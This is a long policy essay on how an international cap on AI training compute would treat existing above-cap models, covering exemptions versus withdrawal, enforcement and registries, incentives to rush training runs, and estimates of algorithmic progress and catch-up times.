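The drafters acknowledge that limits on training are not enough once somebody has trained a system that could cause catastrophe through inference or substantially automate AI development. A model that automates research might never harm anyone directly, but it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for the limits on hardware. The cap works only if methods improve slowly, which is why the draft also bans research into better ones. Enforcing that ban depends partly on how few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, few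 enough for governments to track their employment and interview many of them. Many copies of a capable model could do the same work at once without appearing in employment records. Using an exempt model this way would still break the research ban, but inspectors would have to detect it from what the chips were doing.

Controlling the use of existing models is much harder than detecting a large training run. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Governments would need to supervise even small clusters, and then either detect forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or make sure the chips ran only approved models.

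Negotiators would also have few rules on inference to copy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of rules for AI after training, found that existing laws based on compute thresholds attach no obligation to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a similar gap in the research literature. It adds that inspectors can now tell training from inference by the pattern of computation, but that the two may come to look more alike. This would be a problem for the exemption in the MIRI draft, which relies on the difference to let companies run old models while stopping them from training new ones. If inspectors could no longer tell the two apart, they would have to order the chips switched off, and a company that needs a data centre to serve its customers would benefit little from the exemption.

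Meeting the condition would not automatically require a government to withdraw a model. It could let a company keep offering a closed model for translation and bookkeeping while blocking its use for AI research, provided the monitoring worked. This may not be possible for an open-weight model, because people can run it on hardware that nobody monitors. The argument is uncomfortable here because the exemption is hardest to avoid for open-weight models, and governments could do least about them if the claim that they are safe turned out to be wrong.

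The condition is also vague. By late 2025 MIRI had heard that AI was speeding up development "significantly" inside companies, and it evidently did not regard this as substantial automation. The exemption stops being justified somewhere between a useful assistant and an independent researcher, but the drafters do not say where. The condition is also not a rule in any article of the agreement. It appears only in their defence of the plan, in an argument for acting before anyone has trained such a system. If a model met the condition before the negotiations ended, the negotiators could still add controls on inference. If people discovered afterwards that an exempt model met it, the United States and China would both have to consent to changing the agreement.

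Someone who accepts the condition therefore has no general reason to spare whatever models happen to exist when governments sign the treaty.

### Stopping superintelligence or freezing the frontier

How an exempt model should be treated also depends on the cap's purpose. MIRI's aim is to prevent superintelligence or any other unacceptably dangerous AI. It distinguishes this from the aim of preventing anyone from training a model more capable than those that existed before the agreement, which might suit people worried about job losses. MIRI hopes that the best existing models are some way below the level at which AI becomes unacceptably dangerous, and would keep new models less capable than those only as a precaution.

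Suppose a company wants to give its exempt model another 10^23 FLOP of training to make it better at accounting. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, the extra training is acceptable as long as the result stays well short of danger, and the MIRI draft allows it with the inspectors' approval. If the aim is to freeze capability and the model is already the best in the world, the extra training is what the treaty was meant to stop. A consistent freeze would leave old models in use but forbid their owners from improving them. It might also have to cover better harnesses, even though they involve no training.

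The two aims also lead to different responses when somebody finds an unexpected ability in an old model. Anyone who wants to prevent dangerous AI should be willing to restrict the model, since its age doesn't affect the harm it could do. Someone who wants a freeze would first have to decide whether the frozen level includes an ability that nobody knew about in the year of the treaty.

A limit on FLOP alone cannot freeze AI capabilities. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would continue to improve even under a cap lower than developers now commonly use, because data and algorithms would get better. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match an existing one trained with 5 × 10^26 after a little under six years. Supporters of a freeze would need to keep lowering the cap or stop research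 on data and algorithms, and exempt models would keep their lead only while those measures worked.

Finke mainly discusses when states should relax a cap, and argues that they would have to agree on their reasons for it as well as the limit. Those reasons might include concerns about human extinction, military uses of AI, engineered pandemics or unemployment. States would need the same agreement to decide how a cap applies to existing models. Two governments could agree to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, one to prevent superintelligence and the other to protect jobs, and have no dispute until a company asked to improve a model it already had.

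## The objection that an exemption becomes permanent and weakens the cap

Someone who believes that every model in use today is harmless could still object to exempting them because of what people may do once the exemption exists. Regulators may come to treat the exempt level as normal. Developers may hurry to finish training models before the cut-off date, states with no above-cap models may resent the states that have them, and someone may pass off a new model as an old one. Drafters would need a different remedy for each problem, and would have to consider whether requiring existing models to be withdrawn would damage the cap more than exempting them.

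### How an exempt level comes to look acceptable

Suppose a hospital group asks the agency in the MIRI draft for permission to train a medical model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. The group could point out that R1 took more compute and that people have used it for years. The agency could answer that newer methods might make the medical model much stronger than R1. But they would then be debating whether this level is any worse than what everybody already has, rather than whether it is safe. The next applicant could cite a stronger exempt model and ask for 10^26 FLOP.

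People already argue this way. The reader who wanted MIRI to allow fifty times as much compute reasoned from the fact that the largest existing models had caused no catastrophe. No treaty existed at the time, so the argument doesn't depend on an exemption. But an exemption would make the argument harder to reject, because governments would have signed a treaty that allows those models.

One remedy is to allow the limit to be changed later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a mechanism for updating any compute threshold, and Scher and colleagues expect that states might change theirs after the agreement takes effect. But lowering the limit on training would not affect models that are already finished, so the agency would need power over those as well.

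*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a power. It proposes setting the permitted level so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from there would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI. In its example, the strongest permitted model is Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and the best open-weight model is Model 5. If somebody then leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient, the authority should strongly consider ordering the destruction of Model 8's parameters and lowering the permitted level to Model 7. Going below Model 5 would achieve little, because anyone can have a copy of that model.

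Under this rule, the exempt level could not become a permanent standard. But someone has to estimate the time to danger, and the post concedes that the estimate might be three years when the actual time is one. Barnett's doubts about proving deletion also apply here.

A simpler remedy is to give the exemption an end date. Its effect would depend on whether training methods keep improving. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP just before the cut-off date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, someone could train an equally capable model within a cap of 10^24 FLOP after a little over two years. The end date would then be easier to enforce, because the owner could give up the old model without losing much, but the same capability would still be available in the new one. Replacing the old model might still be worthwhile, since the agency in the MIRI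 draft may test new models but has no clear power to test old ones. If the ban on research works and methods stop improving, expiry would reduce the capability available, but the end date would be harder to enforce because users would lose something they could not replace and would press for an extension.

Dependence on the old models might also grow, because some advocates of slowing down want companies to use them more. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests requiring companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving outside customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would respond to severe risks from automated AI research partly by encouraging companies to move compute and talent into inference and new applications. These are sensible ways to pay for a slowdown, but they would also make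 more people's work depend on existing models.

### How long the exemption would last

Scher and colleagues think their halt could last decades. Finke, who studies how such an agreement should end, recommends five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

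By relaxing the cap, Finke means raising it, preferably in gradual steps. The exemption would end once the cap rose above the compute used to train the exempt models, so no one would have to withdraw them. A first step from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would bring R1 within the limit. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need the exemption until the cap reached 500 times its original level. If the members terminated the agreement, no model would need an exemption. In all these cases the exemption is temporary, but capability never falls below its level at the cut-off date. Finke's plan would therefore reassure critics who object to thirty years under a fixed exemption, but not those who think present models are already too dangerous.

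Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability, because anyone can check the date, but low on accuracy. Developers confident that the agreement would lapse could use the time before it expired to prepare for faster development. The treaties he surveyed offer little guidance on anything more precise, because they mainly set out how a single state may leave, and none gives criteria for ending the whole agreement.

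One condition Finke considers is a low number of AI-related incidents. He assumes that models at least as powerful as today's will probably stay in unrestricted use, so their record could provide some evidence. Many incidents would count against raising the cap, and few would be weak evidence for raising it. But if an exempt model caused a series of incidents, states would prolong the ban on new models while the model that caused the harm stayed in use. To avoid this, drafters would have to let the incident record count against the exemption as well.

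### Whether to hurry a training run

A developer who expects a cap has to decide whether to finish a large run before the cut-off date. In an invented example, a company is due to complete a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in February, and an agreement that exempts every model finished by 1 January may take effect on that date. The company could finish in December by renting more chips and shortening its safety checks, at an extra cost of $200 million. If the agreement takes effect, the new model will earn the company $2 billion more than the older model it would otherwise have to rely on, partly because the cap would stop competitors from training anything stronger. If the agreement fails, the company gains nothing by hurrying.

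Let *p* be the probability that the agreement takes effect on time. Hurrying pays if *p* × $2 billion is more than $200 million, that is, if *p* is above 10%. So even a treaty that nearly everyone expects to fail could start a rush.

Negotiators could respond with a retroactive date, announcing at the start of talks that the treaty will exempt only models finished by that day. If the company believes them, it gains nothing by hurrying. But it may suspect that they will give way, because many customers may be using models finished during the talks by the time the treaty is signed. Let *r* be the probability that they give way. The expected gain from hurrying is now *p* × *r* × $2 billion, and if *p* is 50%, hurrying is profitable if *r* exceeds 20%. The retroactive date therefore works only if the company is confident that negotiators will keep to it, and that confidence falls the longer the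 talks last.

Competition adds to the pressure to finish a model before the cut-off. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called this delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No cap was imminent, but if one had been due in the spring, the same delay might have left Anthropic without its new model while its competitors kept theirs for as long as the cap lasted. A future cut-off date thus puts developers who take extra time over safety at a disadvantage and favours hurried models that have had the least testing.

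Governments could also freeze runs in progress. AI Futures Project proposes a temporary pause in which companies might have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. A company in the middle of a run would have to stop, but it could keep selling access to its existing models. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could require its companies to slow down with little setup time, but acknowledges that companies might generate training data in advance and use it afterwards. A freeze in one country also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, and a rumour of one could set off the same rush as a cut-off date.

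What a developer must have finished by the cutoff date also matters. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If the treaty exempted every model trained by the date, a withheld model would qualify even though no outsider had used it. If the treaty exempted only models already on the market, which is how the European Union limits its extra time for older models, the company would have a reason to release the model early.

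### A lead that stops shrinking

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Without a cap, Chinese developers would reach today's American level in about that time, but American models would have improved by then. A cap with an exemption would stop developers in both countries from training the large models that the Chinese need to catch up. The seven-month lead could then last as long as the cap, unless better methods let Chinese developers close the gap with smaller training runs.

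China would at least have exempt models of its own, including R1. A state that has never trained a model above 10^24 FLOP would have none. It could use open-weight models, which *AI breakout time* puts six to eight months behind the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could use stronger models only if foreign companies chose to sell them.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, though the exemption would let American companies keep the models they already have. To attract other states, they suggest benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, followed by economic sanctions if those are not enough. Shared access would partly answer the complaint, but a government that relies on another country's servers can lose access in a diplomatic dispute. Publishing the parameters would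 remove that worry, but then no one could withdraw the model.

The other remedy is to give everyone the same limit. One way, which *AI breakout time* mentions but does not favour, is to let laggards catch up with the leader and go no further. This would require large training runs after the cap took effect, and inspectors could not be sure in advance that a run using newer methods would produce a model no stronger than the leader's. Another way is to withdraw the strongest models. This would equalise states without new training, but the leaders would have to give up models they own.

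It is hard to judge how much resentment an exemption would cause, but the Chinese reaction to Amodei's September call for a slowdown gives some indication. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did not want Beijing to overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported restrictions on chips for China and measures against unauthorised distillation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times accusing him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The newspaper was reacting to a plan meant to preserve the American lead, so its response doesn't show that China would reject an exemption that covered Chinese models too. States with no models to exempt would have better grounds for the same accusation.

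Companies without above-cap models have a similar complaint. Freedom Bunker cites Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who said Amodei's proposals for legislation would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Under a cap, a newcomer could not train a rival to an exempt model at all. Finke warns that some actor might spend money to keep an agreement in force after safe development had become possible, and the owners of exempt models would be obvious candidates. Their lobbying would make the exemption harder to remove, but it might also protect the cap itself from early repeal.

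### Recognising an old model

If old models are legal and new ones trained with the same compute are not, inspectors who find an above-cap model in a data centre have to establish when its developer trained it. They can learn the number of parameters from the parameter file, but not the training date or the amount of training data.

A register of existing models would help, but negotiators would have to design one themselves. The policies that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from eight proposals include registries of chip locations but no registry of models. Most existing hardware would come under monitoring because its owners would declare it when their state joined. States could require developers to declare their above-cap models at the same time, with a digital fingerprint of each parameter file.

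Fingerprints identify only exact copies. If a company fine-tunes a registered model or compresses it to run on less compute, the new file will have a different fingerprint, even though the change may be legal. The register would therefore also have to record permitted changes, with enough evidence to link each new version to the old one. For comparison, inspectors might also keep a sealed copy of the original or a record of its outputs on a fixed set of prompts.

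States would also need evidence for the date and compute that the developer declared. Koopmanschap and Barten describe two ways to check a declared training run, by cryptographic proof or by repeating the computation. Both depend on records, and a developer who trained a model before anyone planned a treaty may not have kept enough of them. States might have to accept weaker evidence for older models, such as dated publications or invoices for chip time. They would also need a registration deadline to stop companies from adding secretly trained models later.

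Open-weight models have too many variants to register, because anyone can download R1, modify it and publish the result under another name. But inspectors could require anyone running an unfamiliar above-cap model in a monitored facility to prove that it is exempt.

Requiring withdrawal would make some of this unnecessary, because an above-cap model would be illegal whatever its age. But inspectors would still have to show that a model had exceeded the cap, and they could not determine that from the parameter file either.

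### The cost of demanding withdrawal

The argument that an exemption weakens the cap depends on what people conclude when a rule makes an exception for the most powerful. But they may draw an equally damaging conclusion if nobody signs on to the rule, or if everybody sees people breaking it.

Requiring withdrawal could keep governments from signing the treaty. It would ask them to take away products that hundreds of millions of people use, before any of those products had caused a catastrophe. The companies that sell the products would resist, as would their investors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. Those investors bought shares in a company that sells access to above-cap models. If a government refused to sign because of the withdrawal clause, the world would have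 neither withdrawal nor a cap on new training.

Even milder demands have been rejected. Alberto writes that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei called for in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei, whose company had just delayed its own training, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Neither man was discussing the withdrawal of existing models, but if they reject a pause in development, they are unlikely to accept a treaty that also requires withdrawal.

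Governments that did sign would then have to enforce the treaty. On the day it took effect, everyone who kept a downloaded copy of R1 would be breaking the law, and inspectors would never contact most of them. People would learn that they could ignore part of the treaty, and they might then take the ban on training less seriously too, although inspectors could enforce it much better.

Nobody can prove that a company has deleted a closed model. If the cap covered existing models, each government would have to take a popular product from its own citizens while suspecting that its rivals still used theirs in secret. That suspicion could undermine the agreement even if every company had complied.

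Governments can get a single closed product off the market. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) mentions that the American government had Claude Fable 5 pulled in June 2026. Vonk wrote the paper in September with help from Fable 5.1, a later model from the same company. Users who lose one model can usually switch to another of similar strength. They could not do that if a treaty withdrew every above-cap model at once and forbade anyone to train replacements, so they would probably object much more.

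As a compromise, *AI breakout time* proposes destroying the parameters of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, while accepting that nobody can reduce the capabilities already available from the best open-weight models. It argues that most advocates of a pause have wanted to control only future AI, and that this was no longer enough by September 2026 because the strongest models could speed up AI research too much. The compromise avoids a ban that millions of people would visibly break. It also answers the objection that the cap spares the strongest models, because those would be destroyed first. However, the post calls its choice of models a "gut instinct", and the companies could still keep secret copies.

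Both sides are predicting how far people will trust a treaty. For open-weight models, the case against demanding withdrawal seems to me clearly stronger, because anyone could see the rule fail. It is less clear for closed models, because governments could end their public use but might not sign a treaty that required it.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for slower development, mostly without asking for a compute cap. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. As AI Futures Project quotes it, the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter leaves open what governments should do with those tools.

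In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly, but wrote that this did not mean halting training. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. This is a reason to keep existing models even if they are not harmless, but it only justifies keeping them available to researchers.

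His second essay, of 30 November, sets out principles for American legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed such a threshold without matching improvements in safety. They could also block a company's internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which could include an existing model. Outlook India reports that an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also argued that government should have the authority to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that present significant risks. Because these proposals would judge a model by its capabilities and risks, they would not need a general exemption for old models or a general order to withdraw them.

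Amodei treats a model's age as important in one respect. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. AI Futures Project would be stricter, allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research. Either rule would delay research use of a new model without stopping ordinary use of older ones. But after the waiting period the new model could help with research too, and a drafter who wanted a lasting cap would probably not accept that.

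The critics who wanted more than this also focused on what a system can do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would affect existing models only if one of them were that powerful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Amodei's safety case inadequate but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

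### What the polls asked

In an AP-NORC poll that autumn, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% said slowing development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

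No pollster appears to have asked separately whether companies should stop training stronger models and whether they should withdraw the ones people already use. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the closest evidence, a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely. Probably few of them wanted to give up the models they had, but we can't infer that from a question about development, because someone who answers "slow down" may be thinking of next year's model, a nearby data centre or a job.

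## Measurements of how far a compute cap holds back capability

A cap on training compute can slow AI development only if better models need more compute. Developers also improve models through better methods and data. If these improve quickly, somebody will soon train a model within the cap that matches the strongest exempt model. The exemption would then hardly matter, but the cap would also no longer keep new models below that level.

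### What more compute buys

The scaling laws that developers use to predict loss usually take this form:

L(C) = E + aC^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put E at 1.9 and α at 0.093 for small versions of the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. With those values, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the loss above E, and 500 times as much removes about 44%. They note that an earlier study with different data found an α of 0.154, which would raise the 44% to 62%.

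As MIRI notes, the formula holds only while methods and data stay fixed, and a lower loss does not by itself show what a model can do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got closer to abilities by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. They then took families of models that share a recipe and fitted a straight line:

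capability = k ln(C) + b

In this equation, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The average k was 0.168. A 500-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to 0.168 × ln(500), or about 1.04 units, almost exactly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

So if a developer had to cut its training compute from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 overnight and kept the same methods, its next model would be 1.04 units less capable than its last, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also converted their scale into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. On that conversion, the drop shortens the tasks about 47-fold, from a working day to ten minutes.

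This is good evidence that a low cap would severely restrict capability if methods did not improve. The size of the loss is less certain, because the value of k comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The value ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the generations, so the loss could be from 0.75 to 1.24 units.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the factor, here called g, by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year as methods improve. If g is 3, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

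The threefold figure that MIRI cites comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to three. The figure is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only pre-training and the data end before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

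Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with their capability scale. Using the value of k from the Llama models, they calculated b for each frontier model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives a g of about 6. Their range for g runs from 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. The two older Llama generations give g values of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

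The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, the first author of the treaty draft. For each capability level, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how fast the minimum compute was falling. The median g across levels is 16, and an average weighted by his judgment is about 60. His overall guess for the following year was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

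One of Scher's comparisons is between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier and used roughly ten times as much compute. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed the newer model but banned the older, weaker one. However, the newer model uses many more words in its answers, so it costs more to run.

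Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reach an existing level of capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know the level is attainable and can copy published methods or use distillation. It is also the relevant measure for an exempt model, since that model already exists.

His method has problems, some of which came up in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The results for individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000. One critic suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were raising the averages, since their developers had reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing those two models lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the critic conceded the point. The critic still argued that newer models do better partly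 because developers train for the benchmarks and because reasoning models use more compute at inference. Even so, the critic's forecast for one test case over the next year implied a g of about 13.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho works, collected these and other estimates in a 2026 review. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and admits that his guess might change for trivial reasons. Some of the apparent agreement among researchers is misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, of three well-known figures of around 3 or 4 a year, two measure training efficiency and one measures inference efficiency.

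### When a capped model would catch up

Suppose the strongest exempt model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24. After t years of progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what 10^24 × g^t would have achieved at the start. The new model matches the old one when g^t reaches 500, so

t = ln(500) / ln(g)

The last column of the table shows the result if a treaty also halved the speed of research on methods and data.

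| Value of g | Source | Years to match | Years with research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The wait is much shorter for a model only slightly above the cap. R1 used about four times the permitted compute, so models trained within the cap would match it in about fifteen months if g is 3 and in four months if g is 60.

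These figures assume that a developer under the cap uses the whole allowance and has the best methods available at the time. They also assume that equal benchmark scores mean equal capability, that g stays constant and that the exempt model doesn't change. Its owner could keep improving it through post-training, which would delay the date.

The exempt model may also have used compute inefficiently when it was trained. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles in how efficiently models turn compute into benchmark performance. If the 5 × 10^26 FLOP model needed ten times as much compute as the best methods of its time, the effective gap is 50-fold instead of 500-fold. At a g of 6, the new model then catches up in 2.2 years instead of 3.5.

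However, Scher measured his rates while developers kept producing stronger models for others to imitate. Under a cap, the exempt models would be the last large ones, and catching up might slow down once later models had learned what they could from them. The slowdown might come sooner if governments also withdrew the exempt models.

A cap continues to delay capability even after new models have caught up with the best models from before it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a cap ends that growth. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods would have provided about 0.3 of those units without extra compute. On those figures, a cap 500 times below the frontier sets new models back by about two years, after which they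 improve at a little over half the old pace. Ten years after the cut-off date, new models would be as capable as the best models would have been after three and a half years without a cap.

If research continues freely, a cap therefore delays the next jump in capability rather than stopping it. The length of the delay depends on g.

### Whether better methods need larger runs

The calculation also assumes that methods improve as quickly for a run of 10^24 FLOP as for the much larger runs at the frontier, but several recent studies suggest they may not.

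Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They also undid four later refinements to the transformer and found that these helped by about the same factor at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from two changes that help more in larger runs: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, efficiency may have improved only about twentyfold over the decade. They suggest that legal limits on compute could slow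 algorithmic progress substantially.

In one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them, so capability stops rising some time after compute does. If that were right, models that comply with the cap might never match a strong exempt model, however long people worked on their methods. But the paper adds that researchers facing a lasting limit on compute might concentrate on methods for small runs, as university groups already do.

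A cap of 10^24 FLOP isn't small in this sense, though, because it is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. A developer training at the cap would already get the full advantage of transformers. The cap would hold back only future methods whose benefits appear above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody has measured how many there will be. The largest transformers in the experiment used about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the cap. According to the review for Epoch AI, capabilities had also risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress depends on larger runs.

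Better data may account for much of that rise. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined the model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of every year in that period. They trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the resulting models on simple multiple-choice questions. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Overall, efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a lawful model would need almost fourteen years to match the one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

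Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show many of the gains, and they left out post-training and synthetic data. The fourteen-year figure is therefore best treated as an extreme case. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because a large model can learn from almost any data. If so, the gain from data selection would be smaller at 10^24 FLOP than in their experiment.

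### Restricting research as well

Besides capping compute, MIRI's plan would let monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only methods that existed before the agreement. If inspectors enforced this perfectly, g would be 1 and no new model would ever match the strongest exempt one. Slowing research to a tenth of its present speed would multiply the times in the table by ten, giving 57 years if g is now 3 and 15 years if it is now 60.

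A compute cap alone would not stop algorithmic progress, because many useful discoveries need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute was used to develop them. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of them. A quarter required almost no compute to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

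Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so failed attempts and later tests on larger models are missing. Compute requirements are also growing. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, he projected that the median requirement would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports an even larger difference between discoveries that need little compute and those that need a lot. Three improvements that work at any size made a small model 3.5 times more efficient to train. Josephson credits the improvements that need large runs with gains of 10 to 50 times, and thinks they account for nearly all past progress.

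A ban on large runs might prevent the most valuable discoveries while many that need less compute continued. To stop the rest, a treaty would need laws against research, and those laws might miss much of the important work. If Patel and Han are right about data, the laws would have to cover the people who collect and filter text as well as those who design networks. MIRI says only that its agreement would limit improvements in data "to some extent".

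If research continued, governments could lower the cap to compensate. To hold new models at the capability level of the treaty's first day, they would have to divide the cap by g every year. The cap would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years if g were 3, and in a little over one year if g were 60. MIRI's draft requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP. Barnett warns that limits on compute would become unworkable if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

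Someone working in secret on unmonitored chips would start further behind. With 10^22 FLOP, they would have 1/50,000 of the compute used to train the strongest exempt model, and would need about ten years to match that model at a g of 3, or 2.6 years at a g of 60.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Even among models from a single company, more compute doesn't always mean more capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely spent fewer FLOP on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Going by their value of k, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to get the same improvement from a larger run alone.

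Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found better ways to use post-training. With new techniques for reasoning models, developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that spends $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

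The pressure came partly from smaller models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. According to the article, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern of growth.

A cap set between the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the more capable model. A rule that withdrew the models trained with the most FLOP first would also have removed GPT-4.5 before GPT-5. Drafters who want to withdraw the most dangerous models would do better to choose them by testing.

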